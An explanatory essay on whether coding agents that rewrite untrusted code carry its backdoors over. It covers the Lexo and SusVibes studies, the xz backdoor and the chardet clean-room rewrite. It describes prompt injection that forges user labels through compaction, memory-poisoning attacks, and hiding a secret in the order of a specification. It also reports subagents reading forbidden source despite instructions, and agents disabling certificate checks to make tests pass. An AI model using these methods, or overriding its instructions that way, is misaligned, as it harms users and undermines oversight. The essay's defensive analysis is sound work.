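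Part of this advantage comes from how Chang and colleagues chose the files. The C and C++ files contained only memory flaws, which Rust was designed to prevent. The Java and PHP files contained flaws such as path traversal, which survived in 73 per cent of translations. Rust offers no particular protection against those, because a program can manage its memory correctly and still open a file it shouldn't.

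More recent work supports both halves of that explanation. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents translate six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines into safe Rust. To test security, they took mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, and put back 20 vulnerabilities that its developers had fixed. None of the memory flaws among them remained in the translation.

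In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues had six models translate 199 working programs written for five security-related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, rated 80.3 per cent of the originals and 65.0 per cent of the translations as vulnerable. The models consistently replaced weak random number generators with secure ones in code for signing messages. Moving a program out of C also removed errors in handling memory and large numbers. But translation made little difference in the task that checked which files a visitor could read, and SQL injection persisted across languages.

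Most of the flaws that disappeared involved operations that the new language or its standard library offers a safe way to do. But a compiler can't determine whether a visitor should be able to read a particular file, because that depends on what the program is for.

### Flaws that return without being copied

A flaw in the rewrite doesn't always come from the original. The benchmark SusVibes, described in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asks agents to build features in real projects where developers had once introduced a vulnerability and later fixed it. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 57 per cent of cases and secure code in 11.8 per cent. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs* reports a rerun of the 200 SusVibes tasks with four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Between 83 and 95 per cent of the results worked, but 65 to 75 per cent of the working ones contained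 the old vulnerability.

Checkmarx sells security tools and paid for the rerun, and the benchmark deliberately uses features where the natural solution is insecure. The rates for ordinary code are probably lower. Still, an agent could turn off certificate checks to make a download work even if the original had left them on. Disabled checks in a rewrite therefore don't prove that the agent copied the flaw, which could appear even if the agent never saw the original.

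### Direct tests with planted code

In *Lexo*, Lamprou, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested rewrites of deliberately malicious code. They collected ten small packages, some from real supply-chain incidents and some they built themselves. They gave GPT-5 mini the source code and asked for a package that did the same job with any malicious code removed, so the model was rewriting code that it had read and had been warned might be malicious.

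GPT-5 mini handled simple cases well. One package compared two pieces of text, but also gained access to the server's files if it received a particular nine-letter string. The model kept the comparison and dropped the file access. This is the closest published test to the secret value, but the malicious part was easy to recognise because comparing text has nothing to do with opening files.

GPT-5 mini did worse when the malicious part looked like ordinary programming. One package for padding text with spaces also fetched code from a web address and ran it. The model treated the download as a normal operation and did not remove it. It also failed on packages whose harmful part was a compiled file, which it could not read and might copy into the new version.

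The researchers then disguised the malicious code in two of the packages. They had another language model repeatedly revise it, adding error handling and safety checks without changing its effect, until a model no longer recognised it as malicious. One package added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to a computer. The other read a file and printed its contents, but only on machines with a certain setting. GPT-5 mini kept the malicious code in both. In an earlier test on the JavaScript package flatmap-stream, GPT-4o removed the code that stole Bitcoin wallets, but kept it after the researchers had added safety checks and given its file an innocent name.

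GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025, and Lamprou and colleagues report which packages it failed on but not how often it failed over repeated attempts. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test with the agents of late 2026. They would probably catch more, but the ETH Zurich results suggest that an agent can recognise a flaw and still reproduce it.

Lamprou and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with their own system, Lexo, which runs the original code on many sample inputs and records what each function returns. A model then writes a new function from these examples without seeing the old code. With Lexo, the malicious code disappeared from every package, including the disguised ones. In one Python package, a method that had sent the user's settings to an attacker was still there but did nothing.

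This works because a list of inputs and results doesn't record network connections or stolen files. It fails if the malicious code changes the result. For example, a signature check returns only "valid" or "invalid". If one of the sample archives contains the secret value, the wrong answer goes into the examples as correct behaviour. That could easily happen, because the model that writes the sample inputs sees the original code and tries to make every line of it run. Lexo also handles only small functions, typically up to about 150 lines, and correctly rebuilt 86 of 147 harmless packages.

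### What tends to drop out

Even an ordinary rewrite is likely to leave out a lot of malicious code, because much of it depends on things the agent has no reason to reproduce. For example, the .pth file in litellm 1.82.8 had no part in the library's work, so a rewrite of the gateway wouldn't need anything like it. The same is true of most installation scripts. A compiled payload is also likely to disappear if the agent writes its own code to do what the compiled file was supposed to do.

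The best-known payload hidden outside the readable source is the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool and library included in most Linux systems. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became a maintainer, and released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in February and March 2024. The malicious machine code was in two test files that looked like sample archives. Developers test compression tools on damaged and unusual archives, so nobody expected these files to be readable.

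During the build, a script extracted the hidden code and added it to the finished library. The part of the script that started this was in the archive people downloaded to build xz, but not in the public repository. It ran only if someone was building a package for certain common types of Linux system. On some of these systems, the OpenSSH login server indirectly loads the xz library. There, the hidden code replaced a function used to check keys, which let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

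If a developer had asked an agent to rewrite xz in Rust from its C source, the agent would not have copied the backdoor, because it wasn't in that source. The agent might well have kept the sample archives for its own tests, but they were harmless data without the build script. Comparing the two programs' output would have shown nothing wrong, because the infected library compressed and decompressed files correctly, so the developer would have avoided the backdoor without learning of it.

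Jia Tan had also made a smaller change that a rewrite might have kept. One of xz's build files tests whether the computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can reach. A stray full stop made the test always fail, so programs built with that file lacked the protection. An agent that wrote a new build file would probably have removed the full stop, but one that reused the old file, or saw the protection switched off and concluded that xz didn't need it, would have passed the fault on.

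Attacks that depend on memory layout also break easily when code is rewritten. Exploiting a memory flaw often requires knowing what lies next to the overflowing data, and a rewrite usually changes that. In the mujs translation by Wang and colleagues, the agents removed whole fields that the C code used to track memory, because Rust manages it automatically. A rewrite in C offers much weaker protection, since an agent that omits the same length check as the original recreates the flaw, even if the attacker must adapt the exploit.

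Faults in a program's logic survive more easily because they don't depend on how the code is written. A rule such as "accept the archive if this field has this value" means the same in C, Python and Rust. A backdoor of this kind may still disappear by accident, but a user can't count on that. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the agents' translations passed every test the agents had been given but only 62 to 92 per cent of a separate set, so the agents had lost or changed some behaviour without being asked to.

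### The example library in a direct rewrite

Suppose a developer gives the whole example library to an agent and asks for a version in Rust that behaves the same way.

The notice can reach the new code even if the agent doesn't obey it. Agents often carry over comments along with the code they explain, so a faithful translation may include the notice once, near the top of the corresponding file. That is less than the attacker wanted, but the next agent can still read it. A developer who asks for new comments that reuse no text from the old ones has a good chance of keeping the notice out.

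The disabled certificate check will probably carry over, though it may become easier to see. Rust's popular download library, reqwest, checks certificates unless a program turns this off, and the setting that does so has the word "danger" in its name. To reproduce the original's default, the agent would have to write that word into the new code. A good agent might stop and ask. But the manual recommends the setting, and the original's tests may connect to a server with an invalid certificate. The safe version would then fail those tests, which gives an agent trying to make every test pass a reason to choose the unsafe version.

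Whether the secret value survives depends on how well the attacker has hidden it. If the code skips the signature check when a field matches a long, meaningless constant, a current agent may well recognise a backdoor. The attacker could instead let the archive set how many bytes of a digital fingerprint the library compares. If that number is zero, the library compares nothing, finds no difference and accepts the archive. Every line appears to serve the advertised purpose, and the backdoor looks as if the programmer forgot to set a minimum. Safe Rust doesn't prevent this, because comparing zero bytes is legal and returns "equal".

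The helper file is the easiest of the four to remove, because the agent can write the unpacking code itself and accept a slower program. But the agent might copy the file across if the developer has also asked for the same speed, or if it finds no other way to make the tests pass. The developer can easily tell the agent to include no compiled files from the original, and easily check that it hasn't. This protects only the new library, not a computer on which the agent has already installed the original.

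The most likely result is a library that lacks the helper file but keeps both the open check and a well-disguised secret value, which an attacker can still use together. The developer may also be less likely to hear about the danger. If somebody later exposes the backdoor, public databases will list the original library's name and the affected versions. Tools that check a project's dependencies against those lists won't flag the rewrite, because it has a different name or none.

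## What does the agent keep after it has read the code?

A session doesn't change a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Code that an agent reads affects it only while that code, or something written from it, is in the context. The agent can't forget the code on request, but it can start afresh if all of that text is gone. However, coding tools copy the text into several other places, and the code may also have been in the model's training data.

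### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

A model reads its context in order. For each word or word fragment, it computes an internal representation that it can look up later, and it doesn't revise that representation when a later sentence withdraws the earlier statement. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested statements that a later sentence explicitly corrected. In 8 of 9 models, predictions still shifted towards the old value. Such a shift doesn't always change what a model writes, but it means that a correction adds to the old text without erasing it.

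In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word. But when a model was shown two stories and asked which was written with a particular secret, it was right 70 to 79 per cent of the time for four of the five main models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 78 per cent with or without the instruction to keep the word secret.

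When the models were given a stronger instruction to avoid every theme connected with the word, they mostly wrote about something conspicuously different. Opus, told to hide "patience", described a man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. The guesser then picked the right story only 25 per cent of the time, which is below chance, so the secret word was still affecting the story.

Short jokes showed no effect, and only one of the five models revealed its secret in five-paragraph essays. Holtzman and West didn't test code, which probably falls somewhere in between. Tests and interfaces determine much of what a program must do, but the agent still chooses defaults, the order of checks and how to handle errors, and the original code could influence any of these choices.

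Related experiments suggest the same thing. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models played characters and received a scene with some content marked as inaccessible to the character. They often used that content anyway, with net use ranging from 35.6 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know to 74.7 for speech out of earshot. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested whether concepts could be recovered from a model's internal values. A concept the model was told to suppress was harder to recover than one it could discuss freely, but far easier than one that had never come up.

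Telling an agent to disregard the original code may therefore weaken that code's influence, but it takes a new session to remove the text. The developer can check that the text is gone by looking for distinctive lines from the original in everything the new session received, as recorded in the tool's transcripts.

### When the context fills up

A long rewrite may not fit in one context. When space runs short, the tool has a model summarise the session so far and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The old files are no longer in the context, but the agent now works from a text that a model wrote after reading them. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), each later summary builds on the previous one, so a mistaken sentence can remain after the passage that would have shown it to be wrong is gone.

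*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change what seems to have been decided. In the example library, a summary might shorten the manual's remark about connection errors to "certificate checks stay off" and list it as a requirement, making it look like the user's decision.

An attacker can cause this confusion on purpose. Some tools turn the conversation into a single string before summarising it, with plain-text labels showing who wrote each part. An attacker can put a fake label in a file so that the next line appears to come from the user. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this attack on the summarising components of nine coding tools. In five of them, including Cline, Aider and OpenHands, the summary attributed the forged line to the user 87 to 100 per cent of the time. In the other four,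 including Codex and Gemini CLI, it never did, because they record the speaker in a separate field that a file's text can't change.

The forged line in these tests was an approval to run a command. In a live test of a tool called pi, the agent ran the attacker's command in about half of the sessions with the forged line and in none without it. In staged tests with full contexts, the rate was 20 to 40 per cent. An attacker can also forge a request from the user to leave a certain file alone, which could keep a reviewer away from a backdoor.

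Separate fields protect the conversation until it is summarised, but they don't always protect the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and the tool inserted the summary as a message from the user each time. The strongest models usually flagged injected orders when they wrote summaries, but they rarely flagged false information that looked like ordinary data. In one test, the user had named the account to which rent should go, and an attacker's notice named a different one. A security check that worked out the permitted payments from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one model and 59 per cent with another, but it never did so when it used only the user's own words.

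Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on what better summaries could achieve. Suppose a system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part. Let *p*_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the distributions of text the system would see in the two cases. It is 1 if the system could always tell the cases apart and 0 if the distributions are identical. At 0, the system must accept the forgery as often as the genuine text. The distance is close to 0 for the open check, because an attacker's remark about connection errors can match an honest maintainer's word for word.

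The proposed remedy is to keep the user's messages unchanged through compaction and let the security check read only those messages. In 40 attacked sessions with this protection, no attacker's action succeeded. However, the protection restricts only what the agent may do. The agent still reads the summary, so a bad requirement in it can end up in the rewritten code.

A developer can compare every requirement in the summary with what they typed. Dabirsiaghi automated this comparison, which caught 77 per cent of the forged lines and wrongly downgraded 2 per cent of legitimate content. To remove the summary, the developer has to open a new session instead of resuming the old one.

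### Notes, memory and leftover files

Even a new session may start with information from earlier ones. A project's file of standing instructions loads every session, and some agents can edit it. Others keep a memory of facts from earlier sessions, which the tool adds to later ones.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a planted memory lasts. An email assistant read one malicious message, which planted an attack that triggered only when the user mentioned something sensitive, such as their finances or health. After 100 harmless sessions, the assistant still sent the user's details to the attacker in 80 to 100 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 to 85 per cent with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. The test used an email assistant, but a coding agent that reads a library and keeps notes has the same weakness.

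In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, including code, to plant false memories about a user. When the memory concerned actions the agent should take, GPT-5.5 stored it 91.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it 6.5 per cent of the time. Once stored, such a memory came back in 94 to 98 per cent of later sessions on a related subject and 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. An agent that returns to the same library a week later is working on a related subject, so the higher range is the more relevant one.

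Pulipaka and colleagues also tried telling the models not to form memories from outside content. With a simple instruction, GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6 per cent of false preferences and beliefs. An optimised instruction cut this to 1.2 per cent, but attacks adapted to that instruction raised it to 15.2 per cent. For Kimi K2.6, adapted attacks raised the rate from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent.

Using code to block memory storage works better than asking the model to be careful. Das and colleagues stopped the assistant from saving anything in a session where it had read untrusted material, and attacks then succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time. The assistant also lost anything useful from those sessions. That loss would matter little for a rewrite, because a developer can turn memory off while the agent reads the original. If memory was on, they can delete the entries or restore the instruction file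 from an earlier version. Deleting the whole store is safer when a memory system keeps fragments in a database that users can't easily inspect.

The workspace, the folder in which the agent works, is easier to overlook. In experiments described in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite projects in place and then asked them to remove the files they had replaced. The rewritten projects could still contain lightly altered files from the original. A new session that opens such a folder can read the old code again. The project's version history and any installed copy of the library also contain it.

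The developer should therefore start the new session in an empty folder, preferably on a machine that has never held the original. Comparing digital fingerprints will find any file the agent copied exactly, but it will miss a copy with even one changed character.

### The chardet rewrite

Subagents make it harder to know what an agent has read. A subagent is a separate model session that the main agent starts for part of a job. Its own context disappears when the job ends, but its report goes into the main agent's context.

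Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting Mozilla's C++ code, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. It was licensed under the LGPL, which lets anyone use and change the library but requires modified versions to keep the same terms. This requirement had kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In late February 2026, Blanchard began a five-day rewrite with Claude, and in early March he released version 7.0.0 under the much looser MIT licence.

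Pilgrim objected on 4 March that the maintainers had no right to do this because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". In a reply quoted by Willison (2026) in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, Blanchard conceded that the people writing the new code had not been strictly separated from those who knew the old code. But he said that Claude had started in an empty repository without access to the old source, and had been explicitly told not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code. Willison noticed that the rewrite's planning document showed Claude consulting one of the old files.

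Blanchard later published the transcripts and a log of every time old code had entered Claude's context. On the first day, a subagent tried to list all the files in a copy of chardet on Blanchard's computer. Blanchard refused permission and interrupted Claude. The subagent then tried a different command, and Blanchard refused that too. Claude stopped looking there after Blanchard moved the new project out of the parent folder it shared with the old code.

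But the old code was also on GitHub, where Claude could reach it. Blanchard writes in the introduction that subagents read old source in three sessions despite the instructions. The detailed log lists five sessions with reads of the old source, and Blanchard had asked for the files in three of them.

| Date | Old source that Claude read | Why | What Claude took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February, two sessions | charsets.py | Blanchard asked for it | Which encodings belong to which era |
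| 25 February | create_language_model.py and languages.py | Blanchard asked for them | Character substitutions and a table matching encodings to languages |
| 26 February | The file defining the public functions, in two old versions | Blanchard asked for a speed comparison with those versions | Names and types of settings |
| 27 February | universaldetector.py and the public functions file | Subagents decided to read them | A confidence threshold, a table of encoding names and default settings |

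The last read was the most serious. Claude was adding settings so that programs written for version 6 would still work, and its subagents looked up how the old settings behaved. All 567 lines of universaldetector.py were in the context while Claude wrote code, and they included the overall design that chardet had inherited from Mozilla. According to the version history, Blanchard had written 510 of those lines and Pilgrim 32. Claude had finished and committed the new detection engine two days earlier, so this read can't have shaped the engine as first written.

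Blanchard has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the log against the full transcripts. The log also shows that an instruction guarantees little. Refused permissions stopped two attempts and moving the folder ended the local searches, but the instruction itself did not stop subagents from fetching the code elsewhere.

### What the model already knew

Claude would have known about chardet even with an empty context, because its training data included the library. With no files and no web access, Claude could explain how the old detectors stepped through text byte by byte, which two tables they used, and how they chose between encodings that both seemed possible.

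In the description, Claude also got the hierarchy of detectors wrong, left out at least three of them, and gave the wrong formula for confidence in UTF-8, the most common encoding. It gave names to three internal states that are only numbers in the real code. Blanchard concluded that Claude knew the design thoroughly but couldn't reliably reproduce the source.

A user can't remove anything from a model's weights and can only switch to another model, which was probably trained on the same public code. Asking the model to describe the library from memory, as Blanchard did, gives some idea of what it learned in training. A poor answer doesn't prove that the library was absent from the training data, because a different prompt might produce more detail.

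This matters less for security than for copyright. A malicious release that was online for a few hours probably never reached a training set, but an old insecure default in a popular library may well have, along with the programs that copied it. An attacker who invents a new library, like the one in the example, can't rely on the weights.

### What a similarity score measures

Blanchard's main evidence that the new chardet was independent came from JPlag, a program for detecting plagiarism. JPlag converts source code into a sequence of tokens that stand for its grammatical parts, ignoring names, comments and layout. It then finds runs of tokens that two programs share and reports how much of each program those runs cover.

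Between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, JPlag found an average similarity of 0.04 per cent and a maximum of 1.30 per cent. The three matches totalled 47 tokens and came from import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool and a list of short values. Most earlier pairs of consecutive versions scored above 80 per cent. A low average can be misleading, though. Between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 it was only 3.3 per cent because Blanchard had added a great deal of other material, even though the detection code was unchanged. The maximum for that pair was 80 per cent.

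A low score doesn't show that the agent never saw the original. Moumoula and colleagues had agents write 54 ground-up rewrites of six Python projects with the original in the workspace throughout. Forty-two scored below 25 per cent, including six below 5 per cent. Scores often varied widely between runs with the same task, agent and prompt. In 7 of 18 combinations of project and agent, the three runs fell on both sides of 25 per cent. A developer who wanted a low score could keep rerunning the agent until it produced one.

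Other measures may detect more. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) compared short instruction sequences in compiled Java files and still recognised many files that a model had paraphrased. But they checked for false alarms only against unrelated files, which Moumoula and colleagues found makes a test look better than it is. The rewrites in the Moumoula study shared far more outside libraries and distinctive details with the originals than unrelated projects did, but no more than programs written independently for the same task.

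Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, argued against relying on similarity in the legal dispute, because a translation into Lisp would score very low but most people would still call it derived from the original. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's third version, nevertheless saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use the LGPL, saying nobody had identified any protected expression from earlier versions in it. The dispute had not reached a court by June 2026, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

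Fontana's test suits copyright, which protects how an author expresses something, but a backdoor depends on what the program does. In the disguised form of the secret value, the archive sets how much of a fingerprint the library compares. The original might cut both fingerprints to that length before comparing them, while a rewrite might compare them byte by byte and stop at that length. JPlag might find no match between the two programs, yet both accept any archive that sets the length to zero.

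The open check could also escape notice because it is so short. JPlag's standard configuration for Python ignores any shared run shorter than 12 tokens, and a setting that is off by default takes only a few tokens to write. Chardet's new version shows that a similarity score can miss what a rewrite keeps. It deliberately kept the old confidence threshold of 0.20 and table of encoding names so that existing programs would behave as before.

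A high score is more useful because it can help a developer find a file that the agent copied and barely changed. The score does not measure whether the file is harmful.

### A fresh session for the example library

Suppose the developer closes the session that read the example library and opens another in an empty folder, with no memory, no old instruction file and no access to the original online. The new agent has never seen the notice and can't copy the helper file. It also knows nothing about the library's functions or the format of its archives, so it can't write a replacement until somebody describes them.

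If the developer gives the first agent's notes to the new agent, the new agent receives everything in them as part of its instructions. A developer who reads the notes would probably remove the notice, but the open check could remain as a line about compatibility. The secret value could also remain, as a technical detail stating that each archive sets the length of its own fingerprint comparison.

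## Does it help if one agent reads and another writes?

A developer can give the original code to one agent, the reader, and have another agent, the writer, produce the new code without seeing the original. The reader gives the writer only a specification, which describes what the program must do. Programmers call this a clean room, and they used it for decades before AI agents existed. It is good at keeping out the original's text and compiled files but much worse at keeping out harmful behaviour, because the specification can include that behaviour.

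### The Phoenix BIOS

The best-known clean room produced a copy of the BIOS, the small program in a chip that linked the IBM PC's operating system to its hardware. Other manufacturers could buy nearly all of the PC's parts, but a fully compatible machine needed a BIOS that behaved like IBM's. IBM held the copyright on its BIOS code and had printed all of it in a technical manual. *Clones*, a chapter from a history of the personal computer industry, calls the manual a trap, because publication made it hard for competitors to claim that their programmers had never seen the code.

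To avoid copying IBM's BIOS, Phoenix Technologies had some of its engineers read IBM's listing and write a specification of the interface, including the points where other programs call the BIOS. A separate engineer (several, by some accounts) wrote the new code from the specification alone. Phoenix chose someone who had programmed Texas Instruments processors and had no experience with the Intel chips in the PC, which made it easier to believe that the new code was not derived from IBM's. Another group tested the result, and Phoenix recorded everything that passed between the engineers who read IBM's code and the one who wrote the replacement. In many clean-room projects, a lawyer also checks the specification for copied material before the writer receives it. Phoenix released its BIOS in May 1984 and licensed it to manufacturers for $290,000. To reassure them, it bought $2 million of insurance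 against copyright claims.

The procedure is designed to avoid infringing copyright, which doesn't cover what a program does. The law firm Reed Smith says the specification is meant to capture the software's functionality without any of its creative expression. According to *Clones*, programmers who copy a BIOS this way keep testing until the copy acts exactly like the target. If IBM's BIOS had accepted a secret password, a thorough specification would have included it, and the testers would have reported its absence as a fault.

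Courts accept that a reimplementation can carry over the original's behaviour even if its writer never saw the original code. In a US case decided in 1989, the chip maker NEC had hired a contractor to write microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, from specifications alone. Some of the contractor's routines still resembled Intel's, but the judge attributed the resemblance to compatibility requirements rather than copying.

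Security needs almost the opposite filter from copyright. A developer who distrusts the original needs the rewrite to drop some of its behaviour, and doesn't mind if a routine happens to be worded the same way. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026) proposes putting a neutral text between old and new code when modernising software, and treats anything lost in between as something to monitor. With malicious code, the developer wants some losses and has to decide which. The copyright filter does help with injected instructions, because they are text and a specification in fresh words leaves them out.

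### Malus, PHALUS and clean-room-skill

Ayrey and Nolan, in *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, promised to demonstrate clean rooms on a large scale at FOSDEM 2026, an open-source conference. Their website, Malus, offers to replace any open-source package with new code under a more convenient licence. According to the site, one group of agents reads only public documentation and another writes the code. Willison (2026), in *MALUS*, called the site "brutal satire" and admitted he needed a moment to confirm it was a joke. Accounts differ on whether the service works.

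PHALUS, a tool people can run on their own computers, copies that design and describes Malus as functional. According to its draft specification from March 2026, an ordinary program first downloads the package's README, manual, release notes and type definitions (files that list functions and the kinds of data they accept). The program rejects source files and tests, and users can't turn this filter off. It also removes code examples longer than ten lines. The reader turns what remains into ten documents, and the writer receives only those. By default, the two agents are separate requests to the same model, each with its own context. Stricter settings put them in separate processes or containers. PHALUS logs a digital fingerprint of every document that passes between the agents.

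If the original were malicious, PHALUS, or Malus if it works as advertised, would keep anything that exists only in the code from reaching the writer. That includes the secret value and the helper file, which no manual mentions. The reader would also have little opportunity to do harm, since it only returns text. But the reader is instructed to record configuration options and their defaults, and one of the ten documents is devoted to them, so it would pass on the open check along with the manual's excuse for it.

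An attacker who expected PHALUS to be used could also put the notice in the README. The reader might copy it into the specification, the only text the writer is supposed to follow. By default, PHALUS then tries to run the writer's tests, and its draft plan doesn't add a sandbox to isolate them until a later phase.

PHALUS's other checks have little to do with security. The log records which documents passed from the reader to the writer, but not whether they were harmless. PHALUS also compares the new code with the original and flags a similarity above 70 per cent. That limit is loose even for copyright, and Moumoula and colleagues showed that a low score doesn't prove a rewrite is independent. Because one of the ten documents gives the original package's name, the writer can also draw on whatever it learned about that package in training.

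whit3rabbit (2026), in *clean-room-skill*, describes a package for Claude Code, Codex and similar tools as a proof of concept based on Malus's ideas. Unlike PHALUS, it lets some agents read the source code. It uses six agents and keeps their files in separate folders. On the "contaminated" side, a manager organises the work and an analyst reads the source and drafts a specification. A sanitizer, which can't open the source, then removes copied text and identifying details from the draft. On the "clean" side, three more agents plan, write and review the new code.

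The project's Clean Room architecture document warns that prompt instructions alone do not form a boundary. The package enforces the separation with hooks, small programs that the coding tool runs before or after an agent's action. Some hooks stop the clean agents from opening the source and stop the contaminated agents from running shell commands. Other hooks check the structure of each document and search it for source-like text and private names. Folder names must also be neutral, such as "amber-meadow", so they don't reveal the project. However, the hooks work only in tools that support them. They do nothing in the tool Pi, and one Claude Code workflow separates the agents only by context.

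With the hooks active, clean-room-skill would probably stop the notice, and an agent that read the notice could not run the helper file. The open check and the secret value would be more likely to get through than with PHALUS. The sanitizer looks for leaked source, but its instructions don't mention harmful behaviour. The manager also compares the finished work with the original and can't mark a part complete while important behaviour is missing. If the analyst described the secret value as a special case in the signature check, the writer would have to include it. The final reviewer does look for security problems, so it might notice that certificate checks are off, but a well-disguised backdoor would be harder to spot.

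The chardet rewrite was an imperfect clean room by these standards, because Blanchard already knew the old code and that knowledge "could not be cleansed" (*The Chardet Controversy*).

### How much a specification can carry

We can treat the specification as a channel and estimate how much information an attacker could send through it. Specifying one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no setting takes 1 bit. An eight-character secret drawn from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard takes 8 × log₂ 95, or about 53 bits.

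| What the attacker wants to pass | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Certificate checks off by default | 1 |
| A minimum fingerprint length from 0 to 32 bytes | about 5 |
| An eight-character secret | about 53 |
| A web address of 20 lower-case letters, digits and hyphens | about 104 |
| A typical modern public key | 256 |
| A compiled program of 100 kilobytes | 800,000 |

In a sample run in the PHALUS documentation, the reader's work on lodash, a JavaScript library of everyday functions, comes to 12,400 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so 12,400 tokens carry at most about 206,000 bits, though sensible prose carries far less. The compiled program would not fit within that limit even if the reader tried to copy it out, but the eight-character secret would fit more than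 3,900 times.

A 1,000-bit limit on the specification would keep out the compiled program, which is 800 times that size. Everything else in the table adds up to about 420 bits, so all of it would fit within the limit. A shorter limit could exclude the public key and the web address, but any specification long enough to be useful is also long enough to turn off a check.

A small message can also have a large effect, because the writer supplies much of the program itself. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification of a coding agent. Claude Code built a working agent from it, and that agent then built another from the same specification. This worked because the models could already write such a program. They can also write a remote login, so an attacker needs to send only a key and a short request for the login. A web address can be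 just as useful, because the finished program could download the 800,000 bits from it later.

The order of a list can also carry information, which is easy to overlook. A list of 18 settings can appear in 18! different orders, enough to encode about 52.5 bits, nearly as much as the eight-character secret. A writer that hasn't agreed on a code with the attacker won't decode anything from that order, so this kind of hidden message is more useful for stealing information. A hijacked reader that had seen the user's password could encode it in the order of the settings, and the attacker could recover it if the developer published the rewrite. Sorting the list or keeping passwords away from the reader prevents this.

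To change the new code, the attacker has to express the change in terms the writing agent will understand. A person can understand the change too, if the specification is short enough to read properly.

### Narrowing the specification

Fixed fields leave much less room than free text. A form with 20 yes-or-no answers carries 20 bits, which isn't enough for the eight-character secret. Other fields need tight limits, because an unrestricted 64-bit number can hold all eight characters at 8 bits each, and a field that accepts any sentence can hold an injected instruction. Function names also carry text, and they have to match the original's for existing programs to keep working. The developer can get those names by listing the functions their own code calls, so the reader doesn't need to supply any. This also leaves out functions the developer doesn't use.

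A 20-bit form can still pass on the open check if one of its questions is whether to verify certificates. The developer has to settle that question before the reader opens the original, and leave it off the form. They can do this with a list of permitted behaviours. For a download library, the list might allow connections only to the server that the calling program names, require a valid certificate and signature, and allow writing only inside the chosen folder. The form then carries no information about certificates, even if an attacker has completely deceived the reader.

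Writing the list takes some expertise, because the developer has to think of the right rules. The list may also exclude things people need, such as a publisher's unsigned early archives. The developer can allow exceptions if each one comes with a reason. Clean Room already requires a concrete compatibility reason before a public name from the original can cross, and a developer could apply the same rule to behaviour. The original's manual can't count as a reason, since the attacker may have written it. A better reason would be a call in the developer's own program that fails without the exception.

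A public standard is safer still, since the attacker didn't write it. The writing agent can learn how to read a ZIP archive from the published format, and may not need the reading agent at all. But it still needs judgement when following a standard. The standard for JSON Web Tokens, which websites use to show who has logged in, allows tokens with no signature. If a format exists only in the original code, there is no standard to consult.

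*SpecFirst* (2026) fills that gap by having an agent read a program's documentation and run the program on inputs of its choice. The agent may not look up the source or take the program apart. An automated judge searches its command history for violations, and any violation reduces its score to zero. An agent that can't see the code is less likely to find a rare trigger than the model that chose Lexo's inputs. It would still observe a default such as the open check, and preserve it. This approach also requires strict confinement, because the agent runs untrusted code.

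Someone then has to approve the specification, and its length matters a lot. At 230 words a minute, a person could read Monperrus's specification in about four minutes, while one of 12,400 tokens, or roughly 9,300 words, would take about 40. whit3rabbit's attended mode includes points where a person reviews the work. Reviewing one short page is more realistic than approving command after command.

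The reviewer doesn't need a complete account of the original. The writer won't build a malicious feature that the reader leaves out, and if a useful one is missing, the developer will probably notice and can ask for it. Safety checks are the exception, because a missing one may go unnoticed for years. They belong in the developer's own list, where they also give later tests and proofs something to check.

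### Readers without tools

A narrow specification protects the writer, but an injected instruction could still make the reader delete files or send out passwords. The surest protection is to give the reader no way to do either. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, in which one model makes decisions and another reads untrusted text.

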